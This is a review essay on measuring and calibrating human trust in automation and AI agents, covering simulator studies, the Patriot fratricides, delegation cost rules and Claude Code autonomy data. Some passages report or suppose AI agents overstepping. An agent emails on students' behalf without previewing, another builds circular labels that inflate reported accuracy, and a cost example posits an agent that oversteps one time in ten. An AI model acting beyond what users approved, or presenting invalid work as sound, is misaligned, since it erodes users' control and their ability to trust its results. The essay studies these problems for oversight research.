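Behaviour also depends on the stakes, so an operator who rejects a system's advice does not necessarily distrust it. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants searched simulated buildings after a robot had checked them for gunmen. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Suppose a participant believes that the robot's all-clear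 is right three times in four. A search in light armour would take her 8 seconds on average (3 + 0.25 × 20), so she should wear heavy armour even though she thinks the robot is usually right. She should wear light armour only if she believes that the all-clear is right more than 80% of the time.

Akash and colleagues estimate trust and workload from people's behaviour while they work. They model each as a hidden state that is either high or low, and infer trust from whether people follow an assistant's advice and workload from how long they take to respond. They assume that workload doesn't affect whether people follow advice. This simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful in practice, because overloaded operators may rely on an assistant they do not trust.

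### Ratings during a mission

Hartzler and colleagues developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) to measure how trust changes during a task. Operators rate their trust in a system's recommendations from 1 to 5 whenever that trust changes or a prompt flashes on the screen.

The first study had 28 participants. Thirteen had some aviation experience, but only five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. They directed four or eight simulated drones to find survivors of a tornado and bring them supplies. The software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good paths and poor ones that led through smoke or out of the search area. Nobody told the participants about the switches.

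Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding. Their ratings were modestly associated with how they responded (Cohen's *w* of about 0.25, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). Participants accepted only 23 sets unread, so the evidence that high ratings go with blind acceptance is weak. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that the work was too easy; people have little need to trust suggestions when they have time to check them all.

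The ratings did not predict how well participants performed on the mission. Many participants also ignored the prompts until a researcher told them to respond, and no researcher will be there to do so on a real flight. Hartzler and colleagues suggest a simpler choice between "trust" and "no trust" for use in the field.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used the measure in an F-16 simulator. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had almost no flying experience. Each participant commanded four uncrewed aircraft on missions against air defences. The software combined the aircraft's sensor data and displayed its confidence, from 0 to 100%, that each of five radar contacts was a real target rather than a decoy. Participants were to treat anything above 80% as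 a recommendation to attack, but they could check the separate sensor readings first. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

Trust followed the software's accuracy from mission to mission. The average rating was 3.82 in the two missions with mostly or entirely good advice and 2.37 in the two with mostly or entirely bad advice. The effect was large, accounting for 46% of the variance (partial eta squared). The ratings also correlated fairly well with a questionnaire given after each mission (*r* = 0.59).

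However, the ratings had no significant relationship with how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed the advice. Only the questionnaire did, correlating at 0.41 with accuracy and 0.48 with following advice, although Scielzo and Lin say in their discussion that both trust measures were related to performance. Participants filled in the questionnaire after learning how their attacks had turned out, so a successful mission may have raised their trust score, instead of their trust producing the success.

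These studies show that CONS can detect a large change in a system's quality and that pilots can use it in a simulator. They do not establish that a commander could use a pilot's rating to predict whether the pilot is about to accept a bad recommendation.

### Gaze and heart rate

Measuring trust without asking the operator questions would avoid interruptions. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) looked for such a measure in eye-tracking data from 22 participants in the tornado experiment. The study is sometimes relevant to fighter cockpits, but it did not test fighter pilots. The researchers labelled each trust rating high or low relative to that participant's median and examined where the participant had looked in the 30 seconds before it.

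People's gaze was more scattered when their trust was low, which is consistent with checking more of the screen. Gibbs and colleagues trained models to tell low trust from high trust by gaze alone. The best model was right 76% of the time. It identified every case of low trust (a recall of 1.00), and 76% of its low-trust labels were correct (a precision of 0.76).

If 76% of the cases were low trust, a model that always answered "low trust" would get exactly these figures, because it would catch every low-trust case and be right 76% of the time. The published results are therefore no evidence that the best model learned anything useful from gaze. None of the other models was more accurate, and a model trained on some people failed when applied to others.

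Gibbs and colleagues also left out six people whose ratings varied too little. That made sense for training a model, but it would also exclude an operator who always reports complete trust, who is one of the people a safety manager most needs to find. Because the labels are relative to each person's median, even a perfect model could detect only that someone trusts the system less than usual, not whether she trusts it too much.

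Scielzo and Lin tried using heart rate to measure trust in the F-16 simulator. The cockpit's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and they got usable data only from pilots. Heart rate differed significantly in the 30 seconds on either side of a report on the pilot's decision, but by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The difference might reflect surprise, disappointment or relief at the news. With many thousands of readings, a difference can be statistically significant but still far too small to measure a pilot's trust in the software.

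A team that tests 300 physiological and speech measures at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 15 to correlate with trust by chance. It would have to check the promising ones on new people before using them in a cockpit.

### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

A test of whether an operator's trust is calibrated should check which outputs the operator accepted, as well as how many. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two operators each accept 80 of its outputs and say they trust it "80%". Both figures match the system's accuracy, but one operator may have accepted more wrong outputs than the other.

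| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All outputs accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance: share of wrong outputs accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance: share of right outputs rejected | 20% | 5% |
| Right outputs accepted plus wrong outputs rejected | 68 | 92 |

A rejects one output in five, whether it is right or wrong. B accepts nearly all the right outputs and rejects most of the wrong ones. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, A would do better to accept everything, which would give her 80 good decisions instead of 68.

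The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A's mistakes do 176 units of harm (16 × 10 + 16) and B's do 44. Accepting everything would do 200, so A's random rejections now reduce the total harm. Over-reliance and under-reliance should therefore always be reported separately, because a single error rate doesn't show which mistake the operator is making.

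Trust ratings can also show the difference, but only if the operator rates each case. Suppose A reports 80% trust every time, while B averages 90% when the system is right and 40% when it is wrong. B's overall average is also 80% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40). A researcher with only the two averages would conclude that A and B were equally well calibrated.

Acceptance can also mislead, because an officer who accepts a recommended turn may have chosen the same turn herself without relying on the system. To test for reliance, a tester can have her write down her own answer before she sees the recommendation, then check whether she changes it when the two differ. But writing down an answer first also tends to reduce over-reliance, according to research that Ventura and colleagues review, so she may do better in the test than on the bridge.

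Measuring over-reliance requires enough cases in which the system is wrong. B accepted 4 of 20 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 20%, but with so few errors her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 44%. A system that is right 98% of the time would take about 1,000 cases to produce 20 errors. The tester can add recorded or planted errors, provided they resemble the ones the system makes. The tester should also keep results from different conditions separate, because an officer could behave like B in open water and like A among fishing boats.

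None of the CONS studies reported this calculation, although the F-16 experiment provided most of the data for it. Scielzo and Lin knew whether the advice on each contact was right and whether the participant followed it. A breakdown by contact would show whether pilots resisted the bad advice or merely followed all advice less often during bad missions.

### What moves calibration

People seem to judge a system partly by its first few outputs. In the tornado experiment, participants rated their trust in the first three minutes at 2.98 if the suggestions were good and 2.66 if they were poor. They were also more likely to accept good suggestions later in a mission that had started well (an average of 0.68, compared with 0.25 after a poor start). All missions had equal periods of good and poor advice, so overall quality cannot explain the difference. However, Hartzler and colleagues found no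 difference in ratings or responses between the four missions as a whole, so the effect may be fragile.

Scielzo and Lin report a similar effect. Trust was higher in a mission with three good recommendations followed by two bad ones than in a mission with three bad followed by two good. These missions differed in quality as well as order, since 60% of the advice was good in the first and 40% in the second. But trust in the 40% mission did not differ significantly from trust in a mission with only bad advice, even though the gap in quality was larger. This makes it more likely that the early recommendations affected trust. The paper's table and text give different orders of good and bad advice for two missions, and the results make sense only with the order in the text.

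A lucky or unlucky first night with new software can affect how much an officer trusts it. A company can reduce this effect by having her practise beforehand on a mix of cases that shows roughly the strengths and weaknesses the software will have at sea.

One machine's errors do not always lower an operator's trust in the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a simulator study in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each supervised four uncrewed aircraft. In four of six scenarios, one of the aircraft was unreliable. The pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly, which suggests that they judged each aircraft separately. With 13 pilots, however, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who led the study, asked for others to repeat it.

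Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students carry out a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a second set of displays. An aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students respond less to alarms and rely less on the aid when it was silent, whereas misses appeared to reduce only their reliance on silence. A tester should therefore score responses to alarms and to silence separately. An officer who ignores half the alarms but never checks for herself when the system is silent relies too little on alarms and too much on silence. A single trust score might fall in the middle of the scale and hide both errors.

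**Stated confidence.** A system can help operators tell good outputs from bad ones by showing its confidence in each. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with pilots using a decision aid for ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates of the aid's confidence had fewer ice-related stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Pilots could tell from the updates when to doubt the aid, which they could not tell from its overall reliability.

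This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. Scielzo and Lin deliberately made it wrong in their bad missions, so a pilot could see a score above 80% for a decoy. Before giving officers such a display, a company should group past outputs by their stated confidence and check how many were right. If only 70 of 100 outputs marked "90%" were right, the display will lead an officer who believes it to trust the system too much. Even an accurate display may have less influence than experience. Ventura and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy people observed often mattered more than the stated accuracy or confidence.

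**Disclosed limitations.** Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about a system's weaknesses improves their calibration. They randomly assigned the 418 participants to one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction even though the skin had not changed. Everyone then rated 15 predictions.

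People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions *more* than the group that saw no examples (0.73 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1), a difference of about half the standard deviation between participants. Perhaps they took the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or felt that they now knew when to be careful. The difference on a general trust questionnaire disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

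The effect on calibration was mixed. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases they saw, using six benchmarks. On three of these, the case-by-case trust ratings of the informed group differed significantly from those of the group without examples. Whether the example predictions were confident or unconfident did not matter. Disclosing software's faults may therefore not be enough on its own to make users careful.

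The set of 15 cases people received explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introductions explained about 3% more. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experience matter more than what they are told. But part of this result may come from how calibration was measured. If everyone answered 70% regardless of what they saw, people would look perfectly calibrated if the system was right in 70% of their cases, and 20 points off if it was right in 50%.

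Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which predictions were correct and could judge the AI only from the picture and the scores beside it. An officer usually finds out within minutes whether a recommended turn worked, so she has a better chance to calibrate her trust.

**Guiding attention.** *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between an autopilot and their other combat tasks. The aircraft flew live combat manoeuvres, but the autonomy was simulated. Smith and Schnell recorded the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust with and without the system. With it, performance and trust rose and mental workload fell. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

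Better performance with less effort is valuable, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autopilot too little. To find out whether their trust was calibrated, researchers would have to compare trust and gaze when the autopilot was flying well with trust and gaze when it was about to make a mistake. Air Combat Evolution, the US defence research programme that also flew the AI-controlled X-62A fighter, partly funded the experiment. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy.

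Akash and colleagues instead use software that adjusts how much of its reasoning it shows, based on estimates of the operator's trust and workload. More detail can help an operator who is about to accept a bad recommendation, but it also takes time to read. They report that teams did better with adaptive displays than with a fixed one. The approach is sensible for simple recommendations, as long as the estimate of trust is accurate.

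**Training that includes failures.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to manage a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it fail during training. The second group later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. They still did not check everything, and the researchers warned that such training might not completely remove the risk of over-reliance. Even so, an afternoon of realistic failures in a simulator costs much less than an accident, and it gives the tester errors to use in measuring over-reliance.

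### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. It can recommend a launch or, in automatic mode, fire unless someone stops it.

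A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radar missile, apparently heading for the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radar missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because of a fault in its own equipment. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot it down in self-defence.

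The board also said that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly and to trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew accepted a wrong output, which counts here as over-reliance. But the board did not measure the crew's trust in the computer, and trust was only one of several causes. The rules of engagement permitted the crew to fire, the identification check had failed, and the battery lacked its normal communications with headquarters, where somebody might have recognised the aircraft. Even a crew that seriously doubted the computer might have fired with a minute to decide and a missile apparently approaching.

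US Central Command found that Patriot units had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification systems, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic operating method that relied on operators trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

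John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the losses for the service, later gave a broader account of them as a failure of trust. He argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that uncritical trust in automation had spread well beyond the individual crews, and that the Army had automated the operators' work without giving them the training and experience to supervise it. His account is persuasive and fits what the British board found about training, but it remains an interpretation because nobody had tested beforehand how often crews would accept a false classification.

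An instructor could have run such a test by slipping friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified into ordinary simulator sessions and counting how many the crews shot down. The same sessions would also have needed incoming missiles that the computer had classified correctly, because a crew that learned to hesitate at every warning would be in danger too.

### Is trust the right target?

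Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They use "bidirectional alignment" to mean that people and AI adjust to each other, which involves more than deciding whether the person should accept the machine's answer.

In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated, since the tool correctly identified the shorter path, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

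Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a *small world*, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a *large world* they do not, and they may be unable to learn these things even with more information. Calibration assumes a small world. Somebody must be able to say whether the AI's output was correct, the question must be fixed, and the standard for judging the output must stay the same, although advice can change what a person wants. Experimenters who simplify a medical or legal decision to meet these conditions may end up studying a different decision.

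They also argue that deciding whether to trust an AI is only one way people handle uncertainty. Others include following rules, taking small steps they can reverse, and relying on routines. An AI could help people choose between these strategies, or work out their goals and options. A study that records only whether someone accepted a recommendation cannot measure the quality of this help.

The Patriot case shows why this matters even when the output is plainly right or wrong. The object either was a missile or wasn't, so a tester could have measured how often crews accepted false classifications. But the crew also had to choose a strategy, either firing at once or waiting for another few seconds of radar data. A crew could choose the wrong one even if it estimated the computer's accuracy perfectly.

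Researchers can measure reliance without measuring trust, so they don't need a questionnaire. In 2024, Guo and colleagues proposed a way to do this using statistical decision theory. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information and payoffs. They then divide the person's shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Operators A and B rely on their system equally often, so the difference between them lies in the second part.

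Benk and Sokol answer that this method assumes known payoffs and a settled decision problem, so it works only in the small worlds where they already accept calibration. They are right about these limits, but their objection doesn't undermine most of the tests described here, because those tests concern questions with correct answers, such as whether a radar contact is a decoy or whether a recommended turn will clear the ferry. An organisation that can check the answers should do so.

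Their criticism is stronger for AI that helps a commander plan a campaign or a patient choose a treatment. Nobody can mark such advice right or wrong in 100 cases, so an over-reliance rate would mean little. Benk and Sokol would judge the process behind these decisions, by whether the person considered her real goals and chose a suitable strategy. They admit that this is difficult, because few people would call the hiker's decision a success after her injury, however carefully she had made it. They have not yet offered a scale or a test for it, whereas evaluators can answer the simpler question of who accepts which errors by having someone check a log of outputs.

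## How operators decide whether to delegate a task

To decide whether to use a collision-avoidance system, a ship's officer needs to compare how often it fails with how often she would, because the alternative is usually to steer the ship herself. If she would handle a busy crossing worse than the system, she should hand over control even if she thinks the software is mediocre. Psychologists therefore ask operators how confident they are in their own ability, as well as how much they trust the machine.

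### Trust relative to self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray tested this comparison in process-control experiments in the early 1990s. Their best-known paper, from 1994, draws on Lee's doctoral research in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. They could leave a controller on or do its work by hand, and switch between the two as they went. Lee introduced faults and had participants rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in manual control.

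After a fault, trust changed gradually over several trials. Operators tended to leave the controllers on when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. Lee's statistical model predicted an operator's use of each controller from the gap between trust and self-confidence, recent use, and a general leaning towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use, depending on the controller. A further experiment with different faults showed the same pattern.

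Those percentages overstate what the two ratings can predict on their own. An operator who had a controller on a few minutes ago probably still has it on, whatever she thinks of it, so a model based on her habits would predict much of her behaviour without any ratings.

Later research has found only a weak link between trust alone and use. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations from published experiments at between 0.11 and 0.15 (the value varies slightly within the thesis). This means trust accounts for only 1 or 2% of the variation in how much people use a system. Lee and Moray's own 1992 data, from 18 people, showed slightly negative correlations.

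This doesn't contradict the pasteurisation results, because the averages compare different people, while Lee followed the same people over time. Suppose one officer trusts the collision-avoidance system a good deal but trusts her own steering even more, while another doubts the system but doubts her own steering even more. The second officer will use the system more, although she trusts it less than the first officer does. Each of them may still use it more on nights when she trusts it more than usual.

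Patton also ran three experiments in which people could switch an aid on or off. In the first, about 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up while matching barcodes on parcels. The aid signalled when a truck was full and was right 86% of the time. Students who never switched it on had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid, and the gap was smallest among those who chose it both times they had the choice. This fits Lee and Moray's account, but the students gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to match their choices.

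In the third experiment, people picked out hostile ships on a display. Their use of the aid correlated at 0.12 with trust, at −0.28 with self-confidence and at 0.32 with the difference between the two. The difference predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence alone and explained about 10% of the variation. By contrast, Wiczorek and Meyer found in 2019 that trust, rather than self-confidence, predicted reliance. Patton suggests that the two results concern different decisions. Wiczorek and Meyer's participants chose whether to agree with an aid that was always on, while hers chose whether to have an aid at all.

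Groups can also differ in their general preference for automatic or manual control. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated Muir and Moray's 1996 pasteuriser experiment with undergraduates. Unlike the original participants, the undergraduates used automatic control more than manual control.

Operators compare the system with their own perceived ability, which may differ from their actual ability. When the barcodes became harder to match, Patton's students dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%, but their self-confidence barely changed. In the second experiment, people who did badly by hand were no more likely to switch the aid on than people who did well. An officer who has never seen a count of her own near misses may therefore keep the helm because she misjudges her own ability, even if she judges the system accurately.

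Students who trained by hand before training with the aid later chose it more often than students who trained with the aid first, although Patton had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people who have struggled through a job alone have a better idea of what the aid saves them.

### Reliance without trust

An overloaded operator may hand over a task simply because she cannot do everything. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as well established, but the direct evidence is thin. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and use or monitoring, and they disagree:

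- Chien and colleagues (2019) found that under a heavier load people trusted the automation more and followed its alerts more, but relied less on its silence.
- Zhang and Yang (2017) found no effect on trust or reliance, although people looked at the automated task less.
- Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people both trusted the automation less and looked at it less.

The last result comes closest to showing reliance without trust. People normally watch a system more closely when they distrust it, as Lee's operators did, so people who trust it less and also watch it less probably have no attention to spare. But watching a system less is only indirect evidence of relying on it.

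In Patton's own experiments, the effect of difficulty on use of the aid depended on which task became harder. Making the barcode task harder did not change how many students switched on the aid for the trucks (55% and 60% in the two conditions, a difference that could be chance). People used the aid somewhat more when the task it helped with became harder. In the second experiment, they used it more with 20 ships on the display than with 5. In the third, they used it more with 15 ships than with 2, but use with 28 ships was not clearly higher than with 2.

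Whatever makes people depend on a system they distrust, Patton warns that doing so can cause stress and draw attention away from other work.

### A rule for deciding

How people choose is one question and how they ought to choose is another. The following rule is only an illustration, but it brings in costs that a comparison of trust and self-confidence leaves out. An operator should delegate a task if

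*the system's error rate × the cost of its errors + the cost of supervision*

is less than

*her own error rate × the cost of her errors + the cost of doing the task.*

Suppose a clerk can update customer records by hand or have an AI agent do it under her supervision. She gets 10% of updates wrong by hand, while 5% of the agent's updates contain errors that she fails to catch. Each error costs $100 to fix. Her time costs $10 per update by hand and $2 per update when she supervises the agent.

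| Case | Delegating | Doing it herself | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error costs $100 | 0.05 × 100 + 2 = $7 | 0.10 × 100 + 10 = $20 | She should delegate |
| The agent's errors are irreversible and cost $500 | 0.05 × 500 + 2 = $27 | $20 | She should keep the task |
| The same, but she believes the agent errs in only 1% of cases | 0.01 × 500 + 2 = $7, as she sees it | $20 | She delegates and loses $7 an update on average |

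In the second case, the agent overwrites the old record, so nobody can restore it. The clerk keeps a copy when she works by hand, which is why her own errors still cost $100.

How accurate her trust has to be depends on how much an error costs. If each error costs $100, delegating saves money as long as the agent gets fewer than 18% of updates wrong ((20 − 2) ÷ 100). If the agent's true error rate is 5%, she could believe it was 1% or 15% and still be right to delegate. If each error costs $500, the limit falls to 3.6%, and believing the rate was 1% would lead her to delegate when she shouldn't.

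An operator who compares trust in the system with self-confidence is in effect comparing the system's error rate with their own. This leads to the right decision if errors do the same harm whoever makes them and supervising the task takes as much effort as doing it. Neither condition holds in the second case. The agent is twice as accurate as the clerk, so even if she judged both accuracies perfectly, comparing only those would lead her to delegate a task she should do herself.

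The rule also allows for reliance without trust. If other work piles up and the clerk's time becomes twice as valuable, doing an irreversible update herself costs $30 (10 + 20) and delegating it costs $29 (25 + 4). She should now delegate it, even though she trusts the agent no more than before. But a busy clerk may also stop checking the agent's work. If that lets its uncaught errors rise to 7%, delegating costs $35 even with no time spent on supervision, so she would be better off doing the update herself.

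Few operators know these numbers, and for open-ended advice, as Benk and Sokol argue, nobody can count the errors. An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one ruinous loss. Still, the rule shows which mistakes matter. An operator can misjudge how well the system would do the task, how well she would do it herself, how much damage an error would do, or how much effort proper supervision would take.

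### Four studies of delegation to AI

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) report observations of how people hand work to AI. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cover people's preferences and feelings about delegation.

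| Study | Participants | What the researchers recorded | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 240 people | 7,200 choices to accept an AI's output or act alone | Scripted outputs of fixed accuracy |
| Ma and colleagues | 20 professionals | Logs and recordings of work with an agent, plus surveys | One task, 30 minutes |
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 computer science students | Ratings and comments after each of five tasks | Everyone had to use the agent |
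| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 US adults who had used AI | Answers about nine imagined situations each | Nobody delegated anything |

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants carried their opinion of an AI's accuracy from one task to the next, even though its accuracy differed between tasks and experience with one was a poor guide to the next. They used what they believed was a single AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. For every 10 points more accurate they thought the AI was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next.

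Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, requires. Revising too little can change a decision. Suppose our clerk starts out believing that the agent gets 10% of updates wrong, as firmly as if she had seen one error in ten updates. She then checks ten more and finds four errors. She should now expect errors in 25% of updates (5 in 20). That is above the 18% limit for $100 errors, so she should take the task back. If she revises her estimate only half as much, it reaches 17.5% and she keeps delegating.

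People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to its abstract, more confident people relied on the AI less than others with the same beliefs about it, but according to its introduction, self-confidence did not predict delegation after controlling for those beliefs. The experiment therefore supports the role of trust in Lee and Moray's comparison better than the role of self-confidence. It also tested a single choice to accept or reject, which is more like taking a suggestion in a code editor than supervising an agent for an afternoon.

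**Expertise.** Ma and colleagues asked designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task that a large US software company had used in hiring data scientists. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute and explain what it could and could not show.

Left to itself, the agent made up labels from the data and then predicted them from the same data. For example, it might label people who attended few meetings as leavers, then use the number of meetings they attended to predict who left. The model's reported accuracy is above 90%, but the model only rediscovers the rule the agent made up. Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this flaw.

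Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to hand in an invalid solution. Experts tended to break up the problem and question the agent's assumptions, and they finished less. Under the rule, a novice has the strongest reason to delegate because her error rate is high, but she is also the least able to see how often the agent is wrong. The time limit made this worse. The company had allowed candidates several days, and with that much time the careful participants might have finished too.

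Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the task less taxing, but evaluators did not rate their work more highly. Before the task, participants said how willing they were to delegate, but their answers were only weakly related to how involved they stayed. These findings are tentative because the study had only 20 participants, who thought aloud in front of a researcher, and Ma and colleagues present them as a source of hypotheses. Still, the gap between what people said and what they did is a good reason to be cautious about surveys of delegation.

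**Regret.** The students in Pochampally and colleagues' experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's own computer. None had used it before. They had it find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check an assignment before submission. Afterwards they rated each task from 1 to 5.

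Students trusted the agent least with the email (3.10), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). They often regretted that the agent had acted without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and compare it with Sarter and Woods's research on cockpits, in which automation surprised pilots by doing something correct but unexpected.

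A rule that counts only errors leaves out this cost. Suppose the agent oversteps in one case in ten, and the user would pay $150 to prevent each instance. In the first case above, this raises the average cost of delegating from $7 to $22, so the user should do the task herself. If a preview prevented the overstepping and took $3 worth of time to read, delegating would cost $10 and again be the better choice.

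Pochampally and colleagues attribute the students' reaction to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, since the assignment check had higher stakes and did not provoke the same reaction. They class the assignment check as irreversible too, but in that task the agent only picked out a file and looked for missing materials, and the student could still have overruled it. The email may have stood out simply because the agent contacted another person. The study cannot show which feature mattered most, because it had only one such task, used a test email account and asked a single question about each attitude. Every student had to use the agent, so the study measured how they felt about delegating, not whether they would have chosen to.

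Wheeler and colleagues described 45 uses of AI agents, from booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis, and asked each respondent about one use from each of nine areas of life. People said they were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks, and less willing in mental health, physical health and professional matters. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. Many wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person kept the final say.

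Communication ranked high in this survey, but the email task troubled the students most. The respondents may have imagined an agent that drafts messages rather than one that sends them, or they may have underestimated how delegating would feel, since a wrong choice in a survey has no consequences.

Respondents also wanted less automation when they feared losing some of the fulfilment of doing the task. For such a person, the cost of doing the task is negative. If the clerk's enjoyment of making an update were worth $4 to her, her total cost would be $6 (10 − 4), and she would be right to do it herself rather than use an agent that costs $7. Privacy concerns varied a good deal between areas of life, but they did not predict people's preferences once the analysis controlled for the other factors.

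Some organisations that design systems for others knowingly accept a less efficient division of labour so that users will trust the system or feel involved. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people from the space robotics industry, most of them managers. One company let operators abort its system's manoeuvres to increase their trust, although an abort at the wrong time could raise the risk. Another interviewee's team gave astronauts work that the system did not need them to do, so that they would feel involved. Five interviews are too few to show how common such decisions are.

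### Approvals and interruptions in real use

People who use an agent every day repeatedly decide what to let it do, with their own work at stake. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. New users let the agent run every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. The figure was over 40% among people with around 750 sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

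Anthropic interprets the figures as a sign that people learn to step in when they need to instead of reviewing every action. If so, that would suggest good calibration, because a user who knows where the agent goes wrong can focus her attention there.

However, part of the rise in interruptions may occur simply because users have turned off permission requests. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. Without the requests, she can stop it only by interrupting, so she will interrupt more even if she watches no more carefully than before.

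The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Anthropic cautions that some users may just be setting up the product the way they like it (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier). The sample consisted of people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start, and people who had very bad results with the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

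Anthropic also found that the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They didn't jump when new models came out but lengthened smoothly, which Anthropic takes as evidence that existing models could handle more freedom than users had been giving them. Users' behavior therefore probably changed along with the software. Whether users were right to give the agent more freedom depends on how often it went wrong in those longer stretches.

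In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automatic check would replace most permission requests. Users had been approving 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not show that users were careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

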